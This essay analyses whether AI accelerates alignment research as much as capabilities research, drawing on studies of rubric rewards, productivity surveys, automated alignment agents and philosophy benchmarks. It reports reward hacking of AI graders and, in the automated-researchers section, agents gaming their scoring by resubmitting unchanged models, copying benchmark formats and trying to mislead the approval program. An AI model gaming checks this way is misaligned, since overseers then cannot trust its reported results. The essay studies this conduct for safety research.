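That reply is right about correction but less relevant to speed. Revenue is a poor training signal by Wei's criteria, since it arrives late and depends on much besides the quality of any one decision. Carlsmith likewise notes that whether a business strategy made money can be measured, but training on such long-range results takes a lot of time, and there are few of them to learn from. A company can learn from revenue that its research strategy was wrong, but an AI system cannot learn research taste from revenue the way it learns to code from a million scored programs.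 Capabilities research probably gets most of its advantage from quick measurements, with revenue as a backstop.

### The incentive to solve the problem

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He argues that many valuable tasks are hard to check, including designing products, planning a business and finding new approaches to cancer. AI companies want to automate them all, so they will put a lot of effort into training and evaluating AI systems on work that can't be checked quickly. If their methods work, alignment researchers could use them too.

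The argument about motive is strong. Suppose these methods made hard-to-check work twice as fast in both fields, while AI still made checkable tasks 10 times as fast. In the earlier example, capabilities research would become 1 / (0.1 + 0.08) ≈ 5.6 times as fast and conceptual alignment research 1 / (0.35 + 0.03) ≈ 2.6 times, raising the differential speedup D from 0.38 to 0.47. If the methods eventually sped up hard-to-check work as much as checkable work, D would reach 1, which would close the gap but give alignment no advantage. This would require the methods to work as well on alignment as on product design.

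Carlsmith himself doubts that the last condition holds. He expects conceptual alignment research to be harder to evaluate than the sciences that companies most want to automate, and mistakes in it could do far more harm. A company can survey its customers to find out which product designs are popular, but a safety argument can be popular among researchers and still be wrong.

### Training with written grading criteria

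Developers have already begun to act on this incentive. Their most active line of work replaces the missing check with a rubric, a list of written criteria for a good answer. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total becomes the reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes this as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without an automatic check and to improve it on tasks that have one. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) applies the method to research. The model writes a plan for a research problem, explaining how and why it would take each step, and is scored against a rubric without anyone running the experiments.

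In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write short fiction. When they used a fixed rubric, the reward kept rising but the stories stopped improving after a few hundred training steps. They then introduced the criteria one at a time, adding another every 100 steps, and used a frozen copy of the original model to choose the better of two stories on each criterion. The stories kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, and they preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

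This is good evidence that a model can improve on a task without learning from an answer key, human ratings or a stronger AI system. The method works because the model can recognise a better story more reliably than it can write one. Motwani and colleagues confirmed this by having the untrained model choose the best of several of its own drafts. The more drafts it had to choose from, the more often a stronger AI judge preferred its choice to a single draft. But while readers' preferences more or less determine which story is better, readers may prefer a philosophical argument that is wrong.

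Medical and scientific answers are a closer comparison, because they can be false as well as unappealing. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce such answers using either a weak or a strong AI grader, then checked the grader's decisions against those of three leading AI models that played no part in the training. Before training, the weak grader wrongly credited a criterion in about 10% of its medical judgements, according to the majority of the three. Among criteria that the weak grader newly credited during training, the three models unanimously rejected 39% at the first measurement and 65% by the end, because the model was learning to exploit the grader's systematic errors. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

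A better grader did not solve the whole problem. Judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the original on 86% of medical prompts, but judges of the same quality without a rubric preferred the original on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to correctness or to leaving things out. They suggest this imbalance caused the decline, but their analysis is correlational and their judges were also AI models.

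Their explanation would apply strongly to conceptual research. It is easy to require that a safety argument mention deceptive alignment, but much harder to list in advance every way the argument might be subtly mistaken. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related obstacle, that open-ended questions produce vague rubrics, and addresses it by rewriting each question as a specific scenario that a grader can evaluate. That may be fine for training a general assistant, but the hard part of conceptual alignment research is often finding out which specific questions would settle the vague one.

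### Does skill carry over from checkable tasks?

Developers might not need to check philosophical reasoning if training a model to reason on maths and code made it better at reasoning about everything. Skill does carry over between similar tasks. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained on some checkable puzzles improved on others of the same type, by 6.3% in arithmetic and 11.7% in algebra.

The evidence is more mixed when the new task has no check. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model with the same algorithm and number of prompts, changing only the type of prompt and the source of the reward. Some copies practised maths problems with an automatic check. Others practised open-ended chat, with rewards from a reward model, an AI system trained on human preferences to score answers. The researchers then tested every copy on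 maths, code and conversation.

On a conversation benchmark that adjusts for answer length, an AI judge preferred the untrained model's answers to a reference model's only 4.3% of the time. Maths training raised this to 29.9%, so some skill carried over, but chat training raised it to 61.2%. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts, covering many subjects, reached 30.3%, so more checkable practice did not close the gap. The same pattern appeared with a larger model and a different judge.

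The results also count against a simple reading of the verifier's law. On a standard maths test, the copy trained on chat scored 79.2% and the copy trained on maths 79.8%, both up from 71.6%. The chat-trained copy therefore improved at maths without automatic checks, perhaps because the reward model had picked up something about correct reasoning. This would be encouraging for alignment if someone could build a reward model that judged conceptual arguments equally well. But the reward model in the experiment learned from a large collection of human preferences, and alignment has few experts, who often disagree.

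Chat benchmarks and small models are not a close match for alignment research. Yin and colleagues also left out long tasks and the extended reasoning that leading models now use, either of which might make carry-over stronger. The study gives some reason to expect that practice on checkable tasks will improve AI systems' conceptual work, but that this work will lag behind their checkable work unless developers find a way to reward it directly.

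Even a successful method for training AI on hard-to-check work might come too late. Carlsmith worries that companies could automate capabilities research well before the rest of science, leaving little time to apply such methods to alignment. In the earlier example, AI made capabilities research 4 times as fast and conceptual alignment research 1.5 times as fast, and a dangerous system arrived after 2.5 years. If the method appeared after 2 years, 5 of the 8 years' worth of alignment work would remain, and finishing it in the last six months would require working at 10 times today's pace.

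## How much has AI sped up research that can be checked?

Anthropic's training-code test is the clearest measurement of what AI can do when its work can be checked quickly and reliably. Each new Claude model rewrites a small training program to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

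These factors measure how much faster the program runs, not how much faster research goes. They depend on how much waste the starting program contains, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speedups of real training. A company's production code has presumably had a lot of attention already, so it has less waste left to remove. The factor of 52 also doesn't give a value for the speedup S, because Anthropic doesn't estimate how long a person would need to reach 52, or whether a person could. The test is more useful for comparing models with one another and with people, because they all start from the same program. In eleven months, Claude went from achieving slightly less than a skilled person does in a working day to achieving far more.

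Some tasks are still hard for AI even when the results can be checked. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that, in tests reported by AI companies, models generally did better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but had low pass rates on complex debugging problems. Debugging usually has a clear check too, which is whether the fault goes away.

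### Code and experiments inside AI companies

The available figures on the daily work of capabilities research mostly measure output. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic calls the factor of 8 "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former rate. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic lists the job among work that would not have happened without AI, so it did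 not save anyone four years.

Checks on software can also miss a lot. Anthropic now has a Claude model review every proposed change to its code before it merges. The company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which earlier checks had missed. Anthropic's measure of Claude's success on coding tasks has a similar weakness, because the judge is also a Claude model. By that measure, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months before.

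OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. Experiments per active experimenter were also at their highest since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025, although the company had far more computing power by August 2026.

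Running time measures the input to research, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours on a successful one. Agents also still depend on people for longer tasks. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

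### What people report and what trials find

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. This excludes the extra work that inflates the count of merged code. Anthropic still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

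There are good reasons for the discount. In 2025, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a controlled trial with experienced open-source developers using AI tools from early that year. The trial compared work done with and without AI, so it did not rely on the developers' impressions of their own speed. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI made the developers less productive. They also cite a METR survey published in May 2026, in which technical workers estimated their own gains at between 1.4 and 2 times.

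The trial is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, which can work alone for hours, but it is more useful for interpreting surveys. Anthropic cites METR's research as showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses a risk report Anthropic published in February 2026, also notes that it is difficult to get calibrated answers from surveys like these. One plausible cause of the overestimates is that people notice the time they save on typing more than the time they later spend checking the result.

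The same review criticises Anthropic's report for overlooking that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. An aid can change which field finishes first without replacing researchers, so the partial gains are the ones to measure. The best evidence about these gains would come from a controlled trial of 2026 tools inside an AI company. Cunningham and colleagues call for a similar randomised trial, which would measure how much extra productivity each increase in AI ability brings.

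### From a faster task to a faster field

Every figure so far describes a task, a person's output or the activity of agents. By the speedup formula, a whole field usually speeds up much less than the task that AI speeds up most. Suppose an engineer spends 15 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, 10 hours reviewing colleagues' code and 15 hours deciding what to build and interpreting results. If AI writes the code 8 times as fast, the same week's work takes 15 / 8 + 25 ≈ 27 hours, which makes the engineer about 1.5 times as fast. If the engineer spends the saved hours producing more code, colleagues have more to review. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review has become a new bottleneck.

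Anthropic nevertheless argues that the unautomated part of AI research is small. New ideas on the scale of the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. On this view, people would only have to set the direction, which Anthropic estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work, and progress would accelerate even if AI never acquired good research taste.

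Anthropic's own survey is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. If people did less than 10% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, they could produce more than 10 times as much. Anthropic's staff estimate that they produce 4 times as much, and the company thinks that is too high. Much of AI's share of the work must therefore still take time, whether for reviewing code, correcting agents or waiting for experiments to finish. Some of these delays will shrink as models improve, but waiting for experiments may not, since it depends on computing power.

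Something similar happens inside an AI system. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two necessary parts, each of which uses computing power. If each part uses 50 units and AI makes one of them 52 times as efficient, the total falls only from 100 to about 51. Further work on that part would save less than one more unit. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed can only become twice as fast, however able the AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to cause "growth spurts", periods of rapid improvement that stall once the neglected parts use most of the computing power.

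They expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, for example in making a finished model cheaper to run. They expect it to help less with designing new model architectures, where checking takes a lot of resources. Architecture design is therefore another part of capabilities research that is hard to check.

### An estimate for AI research as a whole

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for the process to sustain itself. They ask how much each fixed improvement in AI must raise research productivity for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

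In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both roughly tripled annually, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that 15% more research effort eventually makes training methods about 15% more efficient. They also estimate from past models that the index rises by about 0.065 points for each 1% gain in efficiency, so a 15% gain raises the index by about 1 point (15 × 0.065 ≈ 1). The process can sustain itself if each new point makes research 15% more productive, because that leads to another point. If the productivity gain per point is smaller, the gains shrink from one round to the next.

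To estimate the effect, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They treat the gain from AI at that time as roughly zero. If researchers are now 4 times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point multiplies productivity by the sixteenth root of 4, a gain of about 9%. The table applies the same calculation to other values. METR surveyed technical workers in general, so its range is only a rough guide to AI companies.

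| Productivity gain since February 2025 | Where the figure comes from | Gain per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | Low end of METR's survey | 2.1% |
| 2 times | High end of METR's survey | 4.4% |
| 4 times | Anthropic staff survey | 9.1% |
| 9.4 times | What the threshold would require | 15% |

On these figures, AI research had not reached the threshold by mid-2026. The estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. The staff survey probably overstates the gain, and research output grows less than human productivity because it also depends on computing power. However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. They do not rule out that it will pass 15% soon.

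A speedup of 1.5 or 2 times falls short of the threshold, but it is large for a whole field and could decide whether alignment work finishes in time. The factor of 4 that the earlier example assumed for capabilities research looks too high for 2026. It matches what researchers at one leading company believe about their own output, and the pace of the field probably rose by less.

### Automated researchers on alignment problems

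AI has also produced measured gains outside capabilities research. In Anthropic's project on weak supervisors, two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between floor and ceiling performance in roughly a week. According to Anthropic, Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

The agents recovered far more of the gap, but they also worked much longer. Two people working 40 hours each work 80 hours in total, a tenth of the agents' time. The people recovered more of the gap per hour, although the first part of a gap is often the easiest to close. The agents' advantage was that a company can run many of them at once with few hours of human work.

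*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* is a more thorough test on ten problems:

- sycophancy, or giving up a true answer because the user disagrees;
- jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request;
- prompt injection, in which the model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing;
- power seeking;
- deception;
- hallucination, or making claims that a given source does not support;
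- social bias;
- privacy violations;
- reward hacking;
- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model that showed it clearly and set five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work in parallel. The agents first surveyed the literature. Each then repeatedly proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results and continued until progress stopped, for up to 48 hours.

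Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closed. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%. A method that makes no improvement on even one benchmark scores zero overall, which made it harder to succeed by exploiting a single test. A method also failed if the trained model became clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

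Scores rose on all ten failures. The agents' best methods also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The treated models behaved better in nearly all the automated audits, where another AI model invents new situations to provoke the failure. The results did not generalise when the researchers let agents optimise only one benchmark. The success therefore owed much to the people who had assembled several good checks for each failure and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it.

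The claim that the methods largely preserved general ability deserves some caution. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These methods passed because the test had too few questions to detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Developers would want a stricter check before using the methods in a product.

### The comparison with 28 human researchers

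The researchers also recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, 2.5 years on average. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The researchers implemented every idea, trained the model with it three times and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

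The contest was unequal, and the paper does not treat it as a direct comparison. The people had to submit an idea without testing it, whereas the agents chose their best result from about 150 scored attempts. This selection also inflates the winning score. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points above their true level. The paper adds that its volunteers may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, who might have more time and better resources.

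The entries on deception suggest that the agents' advantage came from being able to test refinements, which the person could not do. The best human idea and the best automated method differed mainly in their refinements. Both had the same core mechanism, which was to train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. In a further comparison, 30 new runs started from the human ideas did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The researchers conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That is plausible on tasks like these, since a poor starting point does little harm when the score soon reveals it.

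The agents saved little elapsed time, taking 6.4 hours compared with eight for a person, but they did save money and human attention. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost roughly $130 over 6.4 hours, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour. The $130 excludes the graphics processors and the work of building the benchmarks.

In a final experiment, closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. With only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, close to the released model's 72%. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, so the comparison favours its method.

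The agents also occasionally tried to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. Others copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or tried to mislead the program that approved their plans. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The paper warns that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that an agent that tried harder could do more damage.

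### The line runs through alignment research

These results show that AI speeds up alignment research too, provided that the research has a good score to optimize. The agents that reduced sycophancy worked in the same way as those that shortened training code. Alignment and capabilities research therefore both include some work that AI speeds up a lot and some that it speeds up only a little. AI greatly speeds up empirical alignment work with good benchmarks, as it does most engineering. It gives less help with conceptual alignment research and the less measurable parts of capabilities research.

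AI could well be speeding up scored alignment work about as much as capabilities research, but nobody has measured this. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data, mostly capability benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, information about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company disclosures. Anthropic and OpenAI produced most of the figures for daily research work, and both sell the tools whose effects they measured.

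When AI speeds up experiments more than conceptual work, conceptual work becomes a larger share of a project. Suppose a project needs six months of scored experiments and six months of conceptual work, and AI makes the experiments 4 times as fast and the conceptual work 1.5 times as fast. The experiments then take 1.5 months and the conceptual work takes 4 months, so conceptual work rises from half of the project to almost three quarters.

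Some empirical work may slow down as well. The automated researchers could only work on failures that already had benchmarks, and some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare to have any. Others may appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days. The study's agents scored about 150 methods per failure because each training run took only half an hour. If every test took two days, five agents would finish five tests in the same 48 hours. The paper warns that alignment may then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

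## How well does AI do research that no quick test can settle?

Most tests of AI researchers give the agent a number to improve. To test AI without one, some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind peer review, with occasional success. At a workshop in 2025, one of three papers by the company Sakana's AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider such results weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers also disagree a lot. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first one accepted.

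### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tried a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They give an AI agent the central question of a good research paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about the "personas" of language models, the stable patterns of behaviour that affect, among other things, how readily a model games a test. The question was whether researchers can split a persona into separate traits, then measure and control each one by adjusting the model's internal weights. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, for instance in medicine or finance. Their accuracy can drop unnoticed when new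 data differ from the examples they started with. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, stays silent when the data change harmlessly, and works without knowing the correct answers.

For each question, a Claude Opus 4.8 agent had six days, $3,000 of AI usage, graphics processors and full web access. It could delegate work to other agents and ask several AI reviewers for comments. People intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the five-day deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

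The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty graphics processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers, though 9 of the 11 people Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

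Even so, the authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm 1 out of 6. The agent working on the alarm considered six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, after small experiments that mostly used artificial data. With more than 100 hours left, it concluded that no such alarm could exist and wrote a paper saying so. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

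The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Its reviewer, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, objected that it had apparently picked its five traits by hand. The agent also trained a model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, so its success may have been partly circular. Africa did find it interesting that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misaligned more broadly. But he thought the paper had not shown that its method could do anything existing ones could not.

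In fifteen rounds of review, the AI reviewer that read the agents' finished drafts never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed these objections alongside minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers were honest but uninteresting. Neither agent started over with a new approach, although each had more than half of its AI budget left.

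Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, developers could train models on the AI reviewers' verdicts. But both papers the AI reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Testing the idea would require a mix of good and bad papers.

Neither question was conceptual by Carlsmith's definition, because experiments could help answer both. The agents failed at parts of the work where they had no score to guide them, such as choosing convincing data and recognising when to abandon an idea. If a human team supplied that judgement, the agents could still save it a lot of time. If engineering is half of such a project and agents do it 10 times as fast, the speedup formula gives an overall speedup of 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times. If engineering is only a tenth of a conceptual project, the same agents speed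 it up by only 1 / (0.9 + 0.01) ≈ 1.1 times.

### What two failures can show

Before the experiment, the median forecast among the people surveyed was a 30% chance that an agent would write an acceptable paper. An agent with that success rate would fail on both questions 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so two rejections hardly count against the forecast. Two failures in a row would have a probability below 5% only if the true success rate were above about 78%. The low scores and the similar mistakes in both runs are more informative than the number of rejections, because they show that neither paper came close to being acceptable.

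To check whether the problem was specific to one model or its software, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found and used a dataset with a naturally occurring shift, a clear improvement. But it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It ended with a negative result and no new contribution. Because they repeated only one of the two questions, this run is better evidence about the choice of model than about the range of research that agents can do.

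The graders were not neutral, since they knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers to the questions and were co-authors of the evaluation. Some of the evaluation's lead researchers are also known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The research team discloses all this and released the reviews so that others could check them, but held back the agent's paper and detailed logs for the still-unpublished question. The design may also have encouraged weak papers, since the agents had to submit something and could not report failure.

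The agents had six days, much less than the original authors took, which might explain their limited progress. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the agents left so much of their budget unused and the reviewers mainly criticised the choice of experiments. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest models, whose AI research abilities the company had partly restricted. The results therefore support only the claim that two leading models of mid-2026 could run an open-ended project from start to finish but not make much progress on its question.

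### Judging philosophical arguments

Philosophy is a closer match for conceptual alignment research, because its researchers have to rely on argument. In 2025, Carlsmith considered leading AI models decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and helpful for thinking through conceptual questions. He also suggested that AI might learn such work more easily than experimental science because nobody has to wait for a laboratory. This is one philosopher's impression, and a model can be a useful conversation partner without being a good researcher, since a person who asks it for ten objections can ignore the eight bad ones.

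Some early studies tested whether AI could pass for a philosopher. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, reports that experts could distinguish text by GPT-3 (2020) from the writing of professionals such as Daniel Dennett more often than chance, but less reliably than expected. Such tests measure how well a model imitates philosophers' writing rather than the quality of its arguments.

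Nobody can grade an AI system on whether utilitarianism is true, but people on both sides of that debate often agree that a particular objection is strong or that it misses the point. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 951 critiques of short texts on ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, AI safety and politics for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. Human experts rated each critique on several criteria, including how central its target was to the text, how successfully it attacked that target and whether its claims were correct.

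One text presents this argument as deriving a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A good critique is that the second premise contains a hidden moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. A tempting but mistaken critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", when it only reports what somebody believes. Three experts gave the mistaken critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its insight.

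Cooper and colleagues had each model rate critiques of the same text and checked whether it ranked them in the same order as a human expert. A model's error was larger if it reversed two critiques that the expert had rated far apart. Random ratings produced an average error of 0.173. A January 2024 version of GPT-4 did only slightly better, at 0.152, while GPT-5 reached 0.080 in August 2025, nearly halving GPT-4's error.

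Extra reasoning time did not explain the improvement. The researchers compared models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. The mode sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, usually by a small amount. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this mode mainly on maths and code, and that the skill does not carry over to conceptual questions. This fits Yin and colleagues' earlier finding that practising maths improved models' conversation much less than practising conversation itself.

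The scores also have limits as a measure of philosophical ability. The ranking compares the models' ratings with those of one person, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the critiques. She also rechecked her biggest disagreements with the strongest AI raters, which may have moved some of her ratings closer to theirs. A model could also score well partly by recognising from the style who wrote each critique, because AI-written critiques were disproportionately weak and the researchers' long ones were almost always strong.

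If the trend in these scores continued, newer models have probably improved on those that Carlsmith used, but the published scores stop at models from August 2025. *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of argumentation tests, found substantial room for improvement even in the best models it covered, especially in assessing the quality of arguments and in reasoning about them. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can come up with a new and correct idea about an unsolved question. The shadow evaluations come closest to testing this, and their agents had good first ideas but could not develop them.

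AI can still save time on conceptual work by supplying objections, but assessing them takes time. Cooper and colleagues needed about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique. If one AI critique in ten is worth having and each takes 10 minutes to assess, a researcher spends 100 minutes for every good one. A model that reliably filtered out the worst half would reduce that to 50 minutes. Whether this is faster than thinking up an objection unaided depends on the question and the researcher.

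### Mathematics and the choice of definitions

Mathematicians also work by argument, but a computer can check a mathematical argument written in a suitable formal language. Lean is the best-known example. The computer accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they cover 372 families of related results from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took an average of about three hours of the computing that ChatGPT Pro uses for its thinking. One manuscript claims progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says that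 a person who had done this would win "an instant Fields Medal". The mathematician Timothy Gowers thinks that AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher within a year, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

These are still OpenAI's claims. The company chose which results to publish and, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, did not release the prompts. Many of the proofs come with a Lean version, but OpenAI accepts that some of the others may contain errors. Even mathematics can be slow to check without a formal version. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about its attempts at ten research-level problems, that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

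A check matters so much partly because most of OpenAI's attempts seem to have failed. When the company announced ten earlier results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many attempts had failed. The October figures suggest a success rate of about 9%, if each family solved one of the 4,000 problems. That rate is very useful if Lean can pick out the correct proofs. With only the poor check from the earlier example, which passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, about 335 right answers and 726 wrong ones would pass, so only 32% of the answers that passed would be right.

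Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether the statement expresses what people care about. Suppose a researcher defines an AI system as honest if every sentence it produces is true. An AI could prove in Lean that a system meets this definition, but the system might still deceive a car buyer by mentioning the new tyres and leaving out the faulty brakes. The researcher could redefine honesty as never trying to create a false belief, but would then need to say what "trying" means for a neural network.

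Cooper and colleagues make the same distinction using voting rules. Whether a set of requirements for a voting system is contradictory is a mathematical question, but whether a formal property captures what people mean by a fair election is a conceptual one. Famous mathematical problems usually reach an AI system after people have agreed on how to state them, whereas in a preparadigmatic field, finding the right statement can be a large part of the research.

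A system that is good at proofs could still help people choose a definition. It might quickly prove that the first definition of honesty counts the misleading car seller as honest. People would have to recognise that this result is absurd and the definition therefore wrong, but that is often easier than inventing a good definition. The advances in mathematics may therefore speed up some conceptual alignment work, especially the formal kind, though they would not let a machine check the final choice of definition.

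### The risk of judging by persuasion

If argument is the only test of an idea, a reviewer may mistake a persuasive argument for a correct one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four relevant experiments with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on a British policy issue from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

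The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, could prepare in advance and earned bonuses for success. Some were later coached by practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said at each point in their own conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
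|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of people. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to canvassers gave about 7p more on average than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to AI gave about 21p more.

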